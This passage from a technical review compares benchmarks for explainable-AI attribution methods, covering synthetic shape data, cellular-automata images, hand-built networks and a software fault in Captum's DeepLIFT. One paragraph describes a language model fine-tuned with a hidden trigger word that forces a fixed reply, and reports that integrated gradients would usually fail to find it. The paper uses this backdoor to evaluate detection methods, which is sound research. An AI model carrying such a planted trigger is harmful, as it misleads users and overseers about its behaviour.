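- **Multiplicative.** The shapes and places are the same, but the second formula applies. If the background is noise centred on zero, the shape changes how widely the pixel values spread but not their average, so no weighted sum of pixels can separate the classes.
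- **Translations and rotations.** The T or L can be anywhere in the image and at any of four rotations, so no pixel position belongs to one class.
- **XOR.** Every image contains both shapes, and each shape is either added or subtracted. The class depends on whether the two signs match. Each sign is positive half the time in both classes, so neither shape alone says anything about the class.

Each task comes with three backgrounds (independent noise, smoothed noise and ImageNet photographs), which makes 12 data sets. The ground truth is the set of pixels that belong to the shapes. In the first two tasks, the positions of both shapes count as ground truth in every image, because a missing T is as informative as an L.

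A useless map that spreads its credit evenly over the image would put 12.5% of it in the right place. Each shape consists of four blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, so two shapes cover 512 of the 4,096 pixels if we ignore the blurring. In the task with moving shapes, the figure is 1.6%, because each image has only one shape and its blocks are 4 pixels wide.

Clark and colleagues also used a more lenient score based on the earth mover's distance. The score is 1 minus the distance the credit would have to move to cover the shapes evenly, as a fraction of the image's diagonal. A map with the right pattern but shifted 9 pixels away from the shape would still score about 0.9.

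They compared 16 methods with random maps and with edge detectors, such as the Laplace filter, which highlight outlines in the picture without using the network. Popular methods often did no better than these baselines. The paper presents its scores as box plots and gives no failure rate.

The interpretation of these failures depends on the background. In smoothed noise, a pixel just outside a shape resembles the noise inside it, so a network can use the pixel as a suppressor variable. A method that credits this pixel may be describing the network correctly, but the benchmark counts the credit as an error. This explanation does not apply to independent noise, because its background pixels contain no information about the class or the noise inside the shape, so using them would not help a good network.

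*EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) combined these data sets with others in a platform where researchers can submit new methods. One addition uses real brain scans from a collection of 1,007 healthy adults. A program adds three to five artificial lesions to each scan, either all compact or all irregular, and the network has to tell which kind they are. Explanations were better if the network had been pre-trained more thoroughly, or on the same kind of scan. The explanations for XAI-TRIS also differed between types of network that performed equally well. A benchmark score therefore applies to a method used with a particular network, and may not carry over to another. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* reuses both the Tetris shapes and the lesions. It first tunes every method's settings on separate images, so a low score is less likely to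 be due to poor settings.

### Pictures made by cellular automata

An elementary cellular automaton is a rule for updating a row of black and white cells. The new colour of a cell depends on its old colour and those of its two neighbours. These three cells can be coloured in eight ways, and a rule assigns a new colour to each, which gives 2⁸ = 256 rules. With 1 for black and 0 for white, rule 30 turns the middle cell black if the three cells were 100, 011, 010 or 001, and white otherwise.

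In *Computational experiments with cellular-automata generated images reveal intrinsic limitations*, Lei, Zanchettin and colleagues (2024) generated images by starting with a random row, applying a rule repeatedly, and stacking the rows. They then shuffled each image's pixels to make a counterpart with the same number of black and white cells. Three standard convolutional networks, VGG19, ResNet18 and GoogleNet, learned to tell the originals from the shuffled versions.

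To test attribution methods, Lei and colleagues divided each picture into quadrants. They left one intact, shuffled the rows of another, shuffled the columns of a third and shuffled both in the fourth. The networks still classified almost every picture correctly. A good method should give the intact quadrant the most credit and the fully shuffled one the least.

When the quadrants were always in the same places, every gradient-based method passed on VGG19 except deconvolution, an early way of sending signals back through the network. Only two passed on the fully retrained GoogleNet and ResNet18. For several methods on VGG19, the intact quadrant got about five times as much credit as the fully shuffled one.

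Some of these methods may have passed partly by luck. The intact quadrant was at the top left, and the team later found that a VGG19 with only its last layers retrained favoured that corner anyway. When they placed the quadrants at random, the ratios fell for all methods, to close to 1 for deconvolution.

Occlusion, LIME and a method that permutes pixels failed on every network. Lei and colleagues call such methods inadequate, but a likely cause of occlusion's failure is that their patch covered only three pixels at a time. Hiding three of the 625 pixels in the intact quadrant leaves hundreds of undisturbed triples, so the output should barely change. Blackening one of five red pixels in the two-colour example had no effect for the same reason.

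### Planted shortcuts and trigger words

Other tests deliberately add a second cue. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) pasted geometric shapes or dinosaurs onto photographs of textures and trained networks to recognise the pasted object. In the balanced version, every object appears equally often on every background. In the imbalanced version, some objects appear more often on certain backgrounds, so a network can use the background as a shortcut. The table gives the share of attribution that falls inside the object, averaged over five training runs.

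| | Convolutional, balanced | Convolutional, shortcut | Vision transformer, balanced | Vision transformer, shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 94.4% | 52.2% | 70.8% | 57.5% |
| Input times gradient | 95.5% | 49.7% | 70.8% | 57.5% |
| Integrated gradients | 94.9% | 53.1% | 67.5% | 49.1% |
| Test accuracy of the network | 86.2% | 92.5% | 81.8% | 95.8% |

All three methods moved credit to the background when it became informative, as they should. Lee and colleagues did not measure how much each network relied on the background, so it is unknown whether the methods moved the right amount of credit.

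For the same reason, the 68% for integrated gradients on the balanced vision transformer is not clearly worse than the 95% on the convolutional network. Lee and colleagues suggest that the transformer may combine patches from anywhere in the image instead of building up from small neighbourhoods. The transformer also misclassified 18% of the test images, so it had not fully learned the rule. If it had memorised some training backgrounds, for example, credit outside the object would be faithful.

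For their text test, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, to reply with one fixed token whenever the prompt contains a trigger word and to answer as usual otherwise. An explanation method should therefore attribute the fixed reply entirely to the trigger word. The researchers trained two versions of the model. The second responded to the trigger more reliably but became worse at other tasks.

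| Method | Share on the trigger word, first version | Share on the trigger word, more reliable version |
|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.06 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.01 | 0.04 |

Feature ablation, the text version of occlusion, replaces one word at a time with a blank and records the change. If the trigger word alone controls the reply, only its removal has any effect, so a perfect score is expected. The method scored perfectly on the second version but only 0.08 on the first, so the first model had probably not learned the rule cleanly, and the other low scores in that column are weak evidence about the quality of the methods.

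Even the Shapley share of 0.67 may be faithful to the model. If the reply depended only on the trigger word, switching that word on would cause the whole change in every order, so its share would be 1 however few orders were sampled. A share of 0.67 therefore suggests that the model also reacts to other words when many words are blank. The planted rule covers ordinary prompts, and training did not determine what the model does with mostly blank ones.

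Integrated gradients have a similar problem. The method follows a straight line from the blank's numerical code to each word's code, and the points in between correspond to no word. Lee and colleagues cite this as a likely reason for the score of 0.04. Even so, a user who looked for the trigger with this method would usually miss it.

### What an accurate network may have learned instead

In all these tests, a low score can mean that the method failed or that the network did not use the intended inputs. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) base this objection on the Rashomon effect, a term from the statistician Breiman. For example, a network that recognises squares may use the whole square, its straight sides or only its corners, and its accuracy doesn't show which.

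Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this with two classes of images. Images in one class had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near the top left edge, while images in the other had a round object in the centre and another near the lower right edge. By design, both objects in each image were relevant. The trained network classified the images with 100% accuracy. They then split each image into one with only the edge object and one with only the central object. The network was still 100% accurate on the edge objects but only 50% accurate on the central ones, no better than guessing.

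The demonstration used only one training image per class. It proves that a network can reach perfect training accuracy without needing all the designed inputs, but it can't show how often this happens with thousands of varied images.

The accuracy results also don't quite prove Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the network ignored the central objects. Suppose a network computes the score 1 + 2e + 0.5c and chooses the second class if the score is positive. The value e is +1 for the second class's edge object, −1 for the first class's and 0 if there is none, and c works the same way for the central object. On full images, the score is 3.5 for the second class and −1.5 for the first. On edge objects alone, the scores are 3 and −1, so all four answers are right. On central objects alone, the scores are 1.5 and 0.5, so the network chooses the second class both times and is 50% accurate, even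 though the central object changes the score.

Larger experiments suggest the same thing but are also less conclusive than they look. Lei and colleagues joined pictures from two automata side by side, so a network could solve the task from either part. They trained on 8,000 images for each pair of rules. GoogleNet's accuracy mostly tracked its accuracy on the easier rule alone, even when that rule filled only a fifth of the picture. Lei and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks inevitably take shortcuts.

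However, the harder rule in each pair may have been too hard to learn. Lei and colleagues measure difficulty by the logarithm of the number of entries in a rule's table, which is ln 8, or about 2.1, for the elementary automata. Their networks started to fail as this logarithm approached 10, and for the harder rule it was always at least 9.89, or nearly 20,000 entries. A network that can't learn one rule can only use the other. The experiment still shows how readily networks find a small informative region. It also shows that a benchmark requiring credit on both parts would mark a faithful map as wrong.

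### Measuring what the network uses

One way round the problem is to ask the trained network which inputs matter to it. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, did this with cartoon birds that have five removable parts. They designed 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 9 tails and 6 kinds of wings, which can form 2,592 combinations, and chose 50 of these as species. To find out how much a part matters to a network, they render the same bird without it and record the change in the logit:

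g_j = f(x) − f(x without part j)

Removing a part could confuse a network trained only on whole birds. Hesse and colleagues therefore included incomplete birds in the training set and labelled each with every species that has all the remaining parts. This probably also weakens the Rashomon effect, since a network that relied only on tails would do badly on birds without one.

They tested 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods. For each image, they ranked the parts by g_j and by the method's attribution, then compared the two rankings. All the methods scored poorly on this comparison. They tended to find the important areas but did not reliably rank them by importance. Among the methods that work with any network, integrated gradients had the best average over all the scores, but the order of the methods varied between networks.

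The measurement g_j does not depend on what the network was supposed to learn, but it has a different weakness because it is itself an attribution method, occlusion of whole body parts. If the beak and the tail are each enough to identify a species, removing only one may change little, so both may appear unimportant. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge treating the network as if it processed each part separately.

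Another of Hesse and colleagues' scores allows for redundancy. It compares the parts that a method highlights with every set of parts sufficient to identify the species, and uses the best match. A network can therefore rely on any sufficient set without lowering the method's score. But a method also gets a perfect score if it highlights a sufficient set that the network didn't use, such as the wings and feet when the network used the beak and tail. To catch such cases, they also keep only the highlighted parts and check whether the prediction stays the same.

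Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, extended this approach to other kinds of data. They turned the birds into black and white silhouettes, which left 47 species with distinct shapes. They then turned each silhouette into a time series by following its outline and recording the distance from the centre at each point. In both cases, the ground truth is again the change in output when a part disappears. A third data set is a table with three inputs between 0 and 1 and the label

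0.5·sin(πx_1/2) + 0.25·sin(πx_2/2) + 0.125·sin(πx_3/2) > 0.6

They compared nine methods, using the overlap between each attribution and the ground truth, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
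| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| RISE (random masks) | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| T-SHAP, sliding windows | – | 0.424 | – |
| T-SHAP, regions | – | 0.386 | – |
| LORE (local rules) | – | – | 0.784 |

The networks' F1 scores were 0.89 for silhouettes, 0.63 for time series and 0.98 for the table. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues argue that these differences don't matter because the ground truth comes from the network's own responses. They are right if the aim is to explain the network rather than the data. If the ground truth came from the labelling rule instead, we could learn very little from a classifier with an F1 of 0.63.

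Several of the differences between methods come from how the tests were set up. On silhouettes, LIME had the lowest overlap but the highest score on a second measure, which checks whether important pixels rank above randomly chosen ones (0.93, where chance is 0.5). LIME worked with whole segments of the image, so it separated the bird from the background without identifying the right part of the bird. The three gradient-based methods scored between 0.50 and 0.56 on the second measure. Their overlaps had a mean of 0.38 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. On a scale from 0 to 1, a spread that wide means many images must score close to 0 and many others close to 1, so few score near the average.

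Kernel SHAP scored 0.007 on the time series. It treated each of up to 1,251 time steps as a separate input, whereas the ground truth was assigned to whole body parts. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues give this mismatch and their choice of reference data as possible reasons for the score.

The gradient scores almost perfectly on the table because the test compares it with a close approximation of itself. The ground truth is the change in output when one input falls by a single step of 0.01, and dividing that change by 0.01 gives almost exactly the gradient.

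The other methods score lower because they measure something different from the benchmark's ground truth. For example, if a network has learned the sum in the formula exactly, the inputs (1, 0.5, 0.5) give 0.765, of which the first input supplies 0.5, or 65%. But the sine curve is flat at its peak, so lowering x_1 from 1 to 0.99 reduces the sum by only 0.00006, compared with 0.0028 for x_2 and 0.0014 for x_3. The ground truth therefore assigns the first input about 1% of the credit. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero would correctly assign it far more, and would score lower as a result.

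Interventions therefore show which inputs a trained network responds to, at least for the changes the researchers tried. They don't show how to divide credit between redundant parts or which pixels within a wing the network uses. A method can also score well because it resembles the intervention, the same bias that Ju and colleagues found in deletion tests for text.

### Removing every other cue

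The alternative is to design data in which only the intended inputs can predict the label. XAI-Units does this with balanced backgrounds, and XAI-TRIS does it with independent noise. Shuffling a whole automaton picture also works, since the shuffled version has the same pixels in a different order. An accurate network must then use the intended region, but it may use only part of it.

Clark and colleagues accept in EXACT that a network may use only part of the shape and that an explanation showing just that part would be equally correct. They therefore include a score that divides the credit inside the shape by the total credit. A map that highlights only one block of a T gets full marks, but credit in the background still lowers the score. However, the score can't detect when a method highlights the wrong block of the shape.

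A network could classify practically every automaton picture by checking one entry of the rule and ignoring the other seven. A 50 by 50 picture made with rule 30 has 2,450 cells below the first row, and about 300 of them lie below the triple 111. Rule 30 makes all of those white, but in a shuffled picture about half are black. If a network checked only this entry, a faithful map would be blank across most of the intact quadrant. Lei and colleagues' test allows for this because it adds up the credit for each quadrant, but a test that expected credit on every intact pixel would fail such a map.

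## Tests on networks whose weights were set by hand

When an explanation method scores badly on a trained network, either the method or the network may be at fault. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Akhavan Rahnama, 2023) calls this the blame problem. Of the five families of evaluation the paper reviews, only one avoids it, because it uses models simple enough that the right explanation can be read directly from them. In a logistic regression, for example, the log odds are a sum of terms w_i·x_i, and each term is the contribution of its input.

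Hand-built networks extend this idea to models with many layers. Researchers write down a rule, choose weights that compute it, and run explanation methods on the network.

### A network that counts colours

The main network in AttributionLab, by Zhang and colleagues, names the most common colour in a picture. It starts with a group of ReLUs that tests whether a whole number x is greater than i:

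I_{>i}(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

With i = 4, an input of 7 gives 3 − 2 = 1, and an input of 4 gives 0. Two of these tests together recognise a single number N:

I_N(x) = ReLU(I_{>N−1}(x) − I_{>N}(x))

For N = 5, the number 5 passes "greater than 4" and fails "greater than 5", so the output is 1. The number 6 passes both tests and 4 fails both, so the output for each is 0.

A colour on a screen consists of three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. The detector for the colour (R, G, B) is

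C(r, g, b) = ReLU(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) − 2)

The outputs of the three recognisers add up to 3 only if all three numbers match, and then the detector gives 1. Filters one pixel wide apply the detector across the image, producing one response map per colour.

The next layers add up each map. A 3 by 3 filter whose weights are all 1, moved three pixels at a time, turns a 6 by 6 map into four partial counts, and a 2 by 2 filter adds those together. Trained filters rarely have equal weights, so Zhang and colleagues also built a version with uneven ones. In this version, several filters cover the same patch, and a second layer scales each filter's output by a multiplier and adds the results. The count stays correct if, for every pixel, the products of weight and multiplier sum to 1. For example, with two filters and multipliers of 1, one pixel could have weights of 0.3 and 0.7 and its neighbour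 0.8 and 0.2.

The counts are the logits, and a few final layers pass them on unchanged. A colour's count equals its average-pooled value multiplied by the number of positions, so this network has one pooled feature per colour. With only red and green, it would make the same decisions as the 16-pixel model that subtracts one average from the other.

The pictures measure 224 by 224 pixels and have a nearly black background, (20, 20, 20). Each contains four shapes in four colours, and about half the pixels inside each shape, chosen at random, are background. The ground truth is +1 for every pixel of the winning colour, −1 for every pixel of another colour and 0 for the background.

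By default, the network also behaves erratically on unfamiliar inputs, as trained networks do. Extra response maps switch on at any pixel that is neither the background colour nor one of the colours to be counted, and random connections feed these maps into the counting layers.

A second network counts white pixels and outputs the remainder when the count is divided by 30. ReLUs can do this, as the example of 8 divided by 5 shows. One layer computes 8, 8 − 5 and 8 − 10, with negative results set to zero, which gives 8, 3 and 0. The next layer subtracts each number from the one before it, which gives 5, 3 and 0. A recogniser for the number 5 then removes every 5, leaving the remainder, 3. The full network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, which makes it comparable in size to ResNet-8, a small standard classifier with 1,227,594 parameters.

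### Scores that depend on the settings

Zhang and colleagues scale each attribution a_j to between −1 and 1 and compare it with the ground truth g_j:

precision = Σ|a_j·g_j| / Σ|a_j|, recall = Σ|a_j·g_j| / Σ|g_j|

Precision is the share of the credit that falls on relevant pixels, and recall is the share of the relevant pixels that receive credit. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and a method passes if it reaches 0.5. If a tenth of the pixels in a picture are relevant, a map that spreads credit evenly over all of them would have a precision of 0.1, a recall of 1 and an F1 of only 0.18.

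Integrated gradients and occlusion both failed with a black baseline and passed when the baseline was the true background colour. Black is one of the unfamiliar colours that switch on the extra maps, although it looks almost identical to the background to a person.

Integrated gradients must give a background pixel zero credit under the true baseline, because the pixel equals its reference value. If the baseline is black instead, the background changes from black to (20, 20, 20), which alters the output. Crediting the background then correctly explains why this picture scores differently from a black one. This credit counts as an error in the test only because the ground truth assumes the true baseline. The result is therefore more a warning about the black baseline, which many people use by default, than evidence against the method.

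Even with the right baseline, software can easily miss the short stretch of the line where the detector responds, because it estimates the integral from a limited number of points. On the line from the background to orange, (255, 127, 0), the orange detector stays at zero until the last 1/362, because the three colour values change by a total of 362 (235 + 107 + 20) and the detector responds only when the combined distance is below 1. The line also passes through unfamiliar colours between its familiar endpoints.

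Attributions also change with the baseline in trained networks. *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments that found this on brain scans, climate data, credit card records and ImageNet photographs. One experiment compared black images, random noise, blurred images and images as different as possible from the input, and none was best. In another, an average image worked better than a black one.

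Morasso and colleagues propose choosing a baseline on the decision boundary, where the network scores the classes equally. AttributionLab's true background meets this condition because every colour has a count of zero, so all the classes tie. A black picture generally doesn't, because the random connections make the counts unequal. But a picture with 100 pixels of every colour also produces a tie, and it's a poor substitute for an empty picture. The condition rules out some bad baselines without identifying the right one, so Morasso and colleagues need a further criterion to pick a boundary point for each input. They tested their method only on small synthetic examples.

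**LIME**'s results depended on which separate software divided the image into patches. It failed with Felzenszwalb's algorithm. It passed with Quickshift at a threshold of 0.5 but would have failed at 0.6, and it passed at both thresholds with SAM, a large trained segmentation model. LIME gives every pixel in a patch the same score, so when a patch crosses the edge of a shape, background pixels get credit too. Even with perfect segmentation, LIME could reach an F1 of only about 0.67 here, because half the pixels inside each shape are also background.

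**DeepSHAP**, a method based on DeepLIFT, passed when Zhang and colleagues ignored the sign of its attributions but failed when they scored positive and negative pixels separately. They conclude that it finds the relevant pixels but doesn't correctly show whether each one raises or lowers the output. However, they ran DeepSHAP with the black baseline and measured its attributions after softmax, and either choice could have caused some of the wrong signs.

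Softmax also makes the ground truth questionable. Suppose three colours have 10, 9 and 5 pixels. Removing one pixel of the second colour raises the winner's probability more than 50 times as much as removing one pixel of the third, yet the ground truth assigns −1 to both. A method that gave the third colour almost no credit would be faithful but would lose recall. If the method explained the winner's logit instead, neither losing colour should receive any credit, because that logit is the winner's pixel count.

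Grad-CAM and two methods that search for a region sufficient for the prediction produce blurry maps with only positive values. Zhang and colleagues therefore scored them only on the winning colour, against a blurred ground truth, and all three passed.

### Checking the tests that need no ground truth

Most researchers have no ground truth, so they use deletion or insertion tests. An insertion test starts from a blank picture, adds the pixels that a method ranks highest, and measures how quickly the class probability rises. With a hand-built network, researchers can check whether these tests rank the methods correctly.

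Zhang and colleagues ranked eight methods by F1 and by each test. The table gives the rank correlation between each test's ranking and the F1 ranking.

| Test | Network that ignores unfamiliar colours | Network that reacts erratically to them |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Sensitivity-N changes random groups of pixels and checks whether the output changes in line with their total attribution. All three tests replaced pixels with black, an unfamiliar colour. Zhang and colleagues conclude that erratic responses to the altered pictures made the tests unreliable, because the output can change when a picture looks strange, even if the altered pixels were unimportant. For the network that counts white pixels, however, black is the real background, and the insertion test had a correlation of 0.94 with the truth.

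The drop from 0.42 to 0.02 is poor evidence for this concern, though the concern itself is reasonable. The F1 ranking used all relevant pixels for the first network but only those of the winning colour for the second. The deletion test ranked the eight methods in the same order on both networks, so its fall from 0.61 to 0.47 must come entirely from the change in the F1 ranking. Recalculating the insertion figures from the published ranks also gives 0.76 and −0.36, which don't match the published figures.

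### One behaviour at a time

Lee and colleagues apply a habit from software engineering, the unit test, which checks one small piece of a program by itself. Each of the tabular tests in XAI-Units pairs random data with a small hand-built network that has one distinctive behaviour:

- **Weighted sum.** The output is Σ w_i·x_i.
- **Interaction.** A yes-or-no input decides which of two weights applies to a numerical input.
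- **Conflict.** A yes-or-no input cancels the effect of a numerical one.
- **Pertinent negative.** An input matters when it is zero, as a heart rate of zero would.
- **Shared inputs.** Some inputs add the same amount to every logit, so they can't affect the probabilities.
- **Shattered gradient.** The gradient jumps at a point where the output barely changes, as in ReLU(x − 100) at x = 100.
- **Logic.** The network computes a formula such as AND or OR from inputs of +1 and −1.

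For comparison, Lee and colleagues trained ordinary networks with three hidden layers on the same data. The table shows the mean squared difference between each method's attributions and the ground truth, averaged over five runs, where zero is a perfect match.

| Method | Weighted sum, hand-built | Interaction, hand-built | Conflict, hand-built | Conflict, trained | OR, hand-built | OR, trained |
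|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.061 | 0.000 | 0.033 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.034 |
| Input times gradient | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.108 | 3.287 | 0.066 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0.010 | 0.034 |
| LIME, no penalty | 0.000 | 0.099 | 0.179 | 0.253 | 0.064 | 0.063 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.000 | 0.128 | 0.470 | 0.574 | 0.352 | 0.180 |

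Every method explains a weighted sum correctly, but their explanations differ once the network is non-linear. Lee and colleagues attribute Kernel SHAP's errors to its use of a linear model. That can't be the whole reason, because fitting the linear model to every on-off pattern would give the same Shapley values that Shapley value sampling estimates. The large difference between the two methods' results must therefore come from the approximation, probably from using too few patterns.

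#### When the gradient is zero

The conflict test produced the clearest failure of gradient-based methods. For example, a network might compute ReLU(x − 10c), where x lies between 0 and 1 and c is 0 or 1. If x = 0.8 and c = 1, the ReLU's input is −9.2 and its output is 0, so the gradient is zero for both x and c. The gradient is also zero along the line from the baseline (0, 0), so integrated gradients assigns zero to both. DeepLIFT does too, because the network's output is 0 at the baseline as well.

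This could matter in practice. In Lee and colleagues' example, a normal temperature usually lowers a patient's estimated risk, but not if the patient has just taken a fever-reducing drug. An explanation with two zeros omits both facts.

Whether the zeros are wrong, however, depends on a convention about which input to remove first. Lee and colleagues define the ground truth for this test by removing c first. The output rises from 0 to 0.8, so c gets −0.8. Removing x then lowers the output to 0, so x gets 0.8. If they had removed x first, the output would have stayed at 0 and both inputs would have received zero, matching the gradient-based methods. Shapley values average the two orders, giving x 0.4 and c −0.4, which also count as errors here, though smaller ones.

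In the interaction test, Lee and colleagues reverse the order and remove the numerical input first. Suppose x and c are both 1, and the weight on x is 3 when c is 1 and 1 when c is 0. By their definition, x gets 3 and c gets 0, while the Shapley values are 2 for x and 1 for c. The order of removal favours the gradient-based methods in one test and puts them at a disadvantage in the other. All of these attributions add up to the change in output, so none is wrong by that standard.

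#### A fault in widely used software

The shared-inputs test exposed an error that doesn't depend on any such choice. The shared inputs should get zero attribution, but DeepLIFT, as implemented in the popular library Captum, gave them a mean squared attribution of 62.9.

Shrikumar and colleagues, who designed DeepLIFT, had recommended explaining the logits and then normalising. Normalising subtracts an input's average contribution over all classes from its contribution to each class, so an input that adds 2 to every logit ends up with 2 − 2 = 0 for each class. Captum instead normalised when users explained the probabilities but not when they explained the logits. When Lee and colleagues followed the original recommendation, the error fell to 0.000, compared with 0.991 for logits without normalisation.

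The same faulty software produced an error of only 0.002 on the trained network, so a researcher who tested only trained networks would probably have missed the fault. The fault could also have affected other studies that used Captum to explain probabilities with DeepLIFT or methods derived from it. Zhang and colleagues measured DeepSHAP after softmax, so the sign errors they reported would need rechecking if they used Captum.

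### Classifiers made of rules and logic

Setting a model's logic by hand predates both benchmarks. In *Evaluating local explanation methods on ground truth*, Guidotti (2021) proposed generating synthetic transparent classifiers, whose reason for every decision is known by design. Earlier work had often checked only whether an explanation reproduced the classifier's decision, and Guidotti objected that an explanation can do that while giving different reasons from the classifier's.

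Akhavan Rahnama describes one of these generators, which builds a classifier from a polynomial. To explain an input, it finds the closest point on the decision boundary and uses the polynomial's derivatives there as the ground truth. For example, if the classifier accepts every point outside the circle x_1² + x_2² = 25, the closest boundary point to the input (6, 8) is (3, 4), where the derivatives are 6 and 8. The ground truth thus gives the second feature a third more weight than the first. Integrated gradients and Shapley values with a zero baseline would give the features 36 and 64, a ratio of 9 to 16, because they measure each feature's contribution to the total rather than sensitivity near the boundary.

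Guidotti's generator was meant to produce classifiers, but the software package teex has since used it to produce labelled data, according to the package's documentation, *Generating data with available g.t. feature importance explanations*. If a researcher trains a new model on this data, the blame problem returns.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also point out that a classifier made of rules, with no network inside, can test only methods that rely on inputs and outputs. Grad-CAM uses a network's response maps, and DeepLIFT passes its signal through a network's layers, so testing them requires a network that implements the same logic.

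Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023), in *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, built such a network from logic gates. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and a bias and limits the result to between 0 and 1. For inputs of 0 or 1, three kinds of unit are enough:

- AND has weights of 1 and 1 and a bias of −1.
- OR has weights of 1 and 1 and no bias.
- NOT has a weight of −1 and a bias of 1.

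Convolutional layers combine small patterns into objects of 6 by 6 pixels, and later layers detect which objects are at which of nine positions. One class requires an object at one position, another requires it at exactly one of two positions, and a third requires it to be absent from four positions.

Integrated gradients scored highest of the 14 methods, with 0.93 out of 1, followed by input times gradient with 0.86. Kernel SHAP scored 0.45, LIME and occlusion 0.43 each, and Grad-CAM 0.33. The design of the ground truth helps explain this order. Where a pattern counts in favour of a class, Brandt and colleagues multiply each pixel by its filter weight, which is close to what the top two methods calculate. Grad-CAM's low score is also partly due to a real error, because it highlighted every copy of an object, including copies at positions that the later layers ignore.

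No method fully explained the class defined by absence. A NOT unit is active because its input is zero, and zero is also the black baseline, so a method that compares the two gives that input no credit. XAI-Units' pertinent-negative test addresses the same problem, and integrated gradients had an error of 0.000 on it. But Lee and colleagues define the test's ground truth by setting an input to zero and recording the change, so an input that is already zero gets no credit, although they write that a good method should give it some. A perfect score on their test therefore doesn't mean that a method can explain an absence.

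Few of the newest image benchmarks still use hand-set weights. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books, trains a network on the resulting images and says it is reasonable to assume that the network uses the shapes. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues measure what a trained network responds to. Hand-setting has advanced further for transformers, the architecture behind language models, where a compiler can turn a program into weights.

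### What a failure proves

Zhang and colleagues call a method faithful across F, the set of networks on which it is claimed to work, if its faithfulness, measured by M, is at least a threshold γ for every network f in F. A single network below γ therefore refutes the claim, but a pass on one network doesn't show that the method would pass on the others. For this reason, they present AttributionLab as a sanity check and warn that an evaluation based only on designed networks might be biased.

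A refutation still requires that the hand-built network belong to F and that the ground truth measure the same quantity as the method. The second condition fails more often than the benchmarks' scores suggest. Integrated gradients with a black baseline and the zeros in the conflict test are both defensible as measures of a slightly different quantity. Captum's credit for inputs that can't affect the probabilities and Grad-CAM's credit for objects at ignored positions can't be defended that way.

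On the first condition, Akhavan Rahnama objects that success on a transparent model may not carry over to the complex, unreadable models that these explanation methods were designed for. Hand-built networks avoid the blame problem, but this objection still applies to them.

Zhang and colleagues try to make their networks realistic by using conventional layers, a realistic size and uneven filter weights, but concede that they don't fully resemble trained ones. They also applied the same methods to VGG-16 trained on ImageNet and saw similar behaviour, such as LIME's dependence on segmentation, but could judge those maps only by eye. Brandt and colleagues likewise say they gave up realism to obtain a ground truth. Lee and colleagues argue that only a synthetic model can guarantee the expected behaviour, that conflicts and interactions between inputs also occur in real applications, and that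 their trained versions allow a comparison.

In that comparison, failures didn't always carry over to the trained network either. In the conflict test, the error of integrated gradients fell from 0.175 on the hand-built network to 0.060 on the trained one, and DeepLIFT's fell about as much. For input times gradient, the error fell from 3.287 to 0.066 in the OR test and from 11.9 to 0.95 in the pertinent-negative test. In a hand-built network, a few units perform the whole cancellation, and one inactive ReLU blocks the entire gradient. Lee and colleagues suspect that a trained network spreads the cancellation over many neurons, so some of the gradient survives.

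Even the order of the methods changed. In the conflict test, Shapley value sampling was clearly the best on the hand-built network (0.055 against 0.175 for integrated gradients) but slightly behind on the trained one (0.068 against 0.060), though the difference on the trained network was well within the variation between runs. The trained figures are also less certain because Lee and colleagues used the intended rule as the reference, and the trained networks had not learned it perfectly.

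The shattered-gradient test, which measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, gave the opposite result. Input times gradient scored 1.9 on the hand-built network and 96.6 on a trained network that had learned the same function almost exactly. The hand-built network therefore made the method look far more stable than it was on the trained one.

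## Tests that ask researchers to recover a known algorithm

A correct attribution may not show how a network computes its answer. The two red-and-green networks, ReLU(r + g − 1) and min(r, ReLU(2g − 1)), have identical Shapley values but compute their output differently. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover the procedure a network uses. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into breaking a network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposals. As with heat maps, the proposals are hard to test because nobody knows the correct explanation for an ordinary network.

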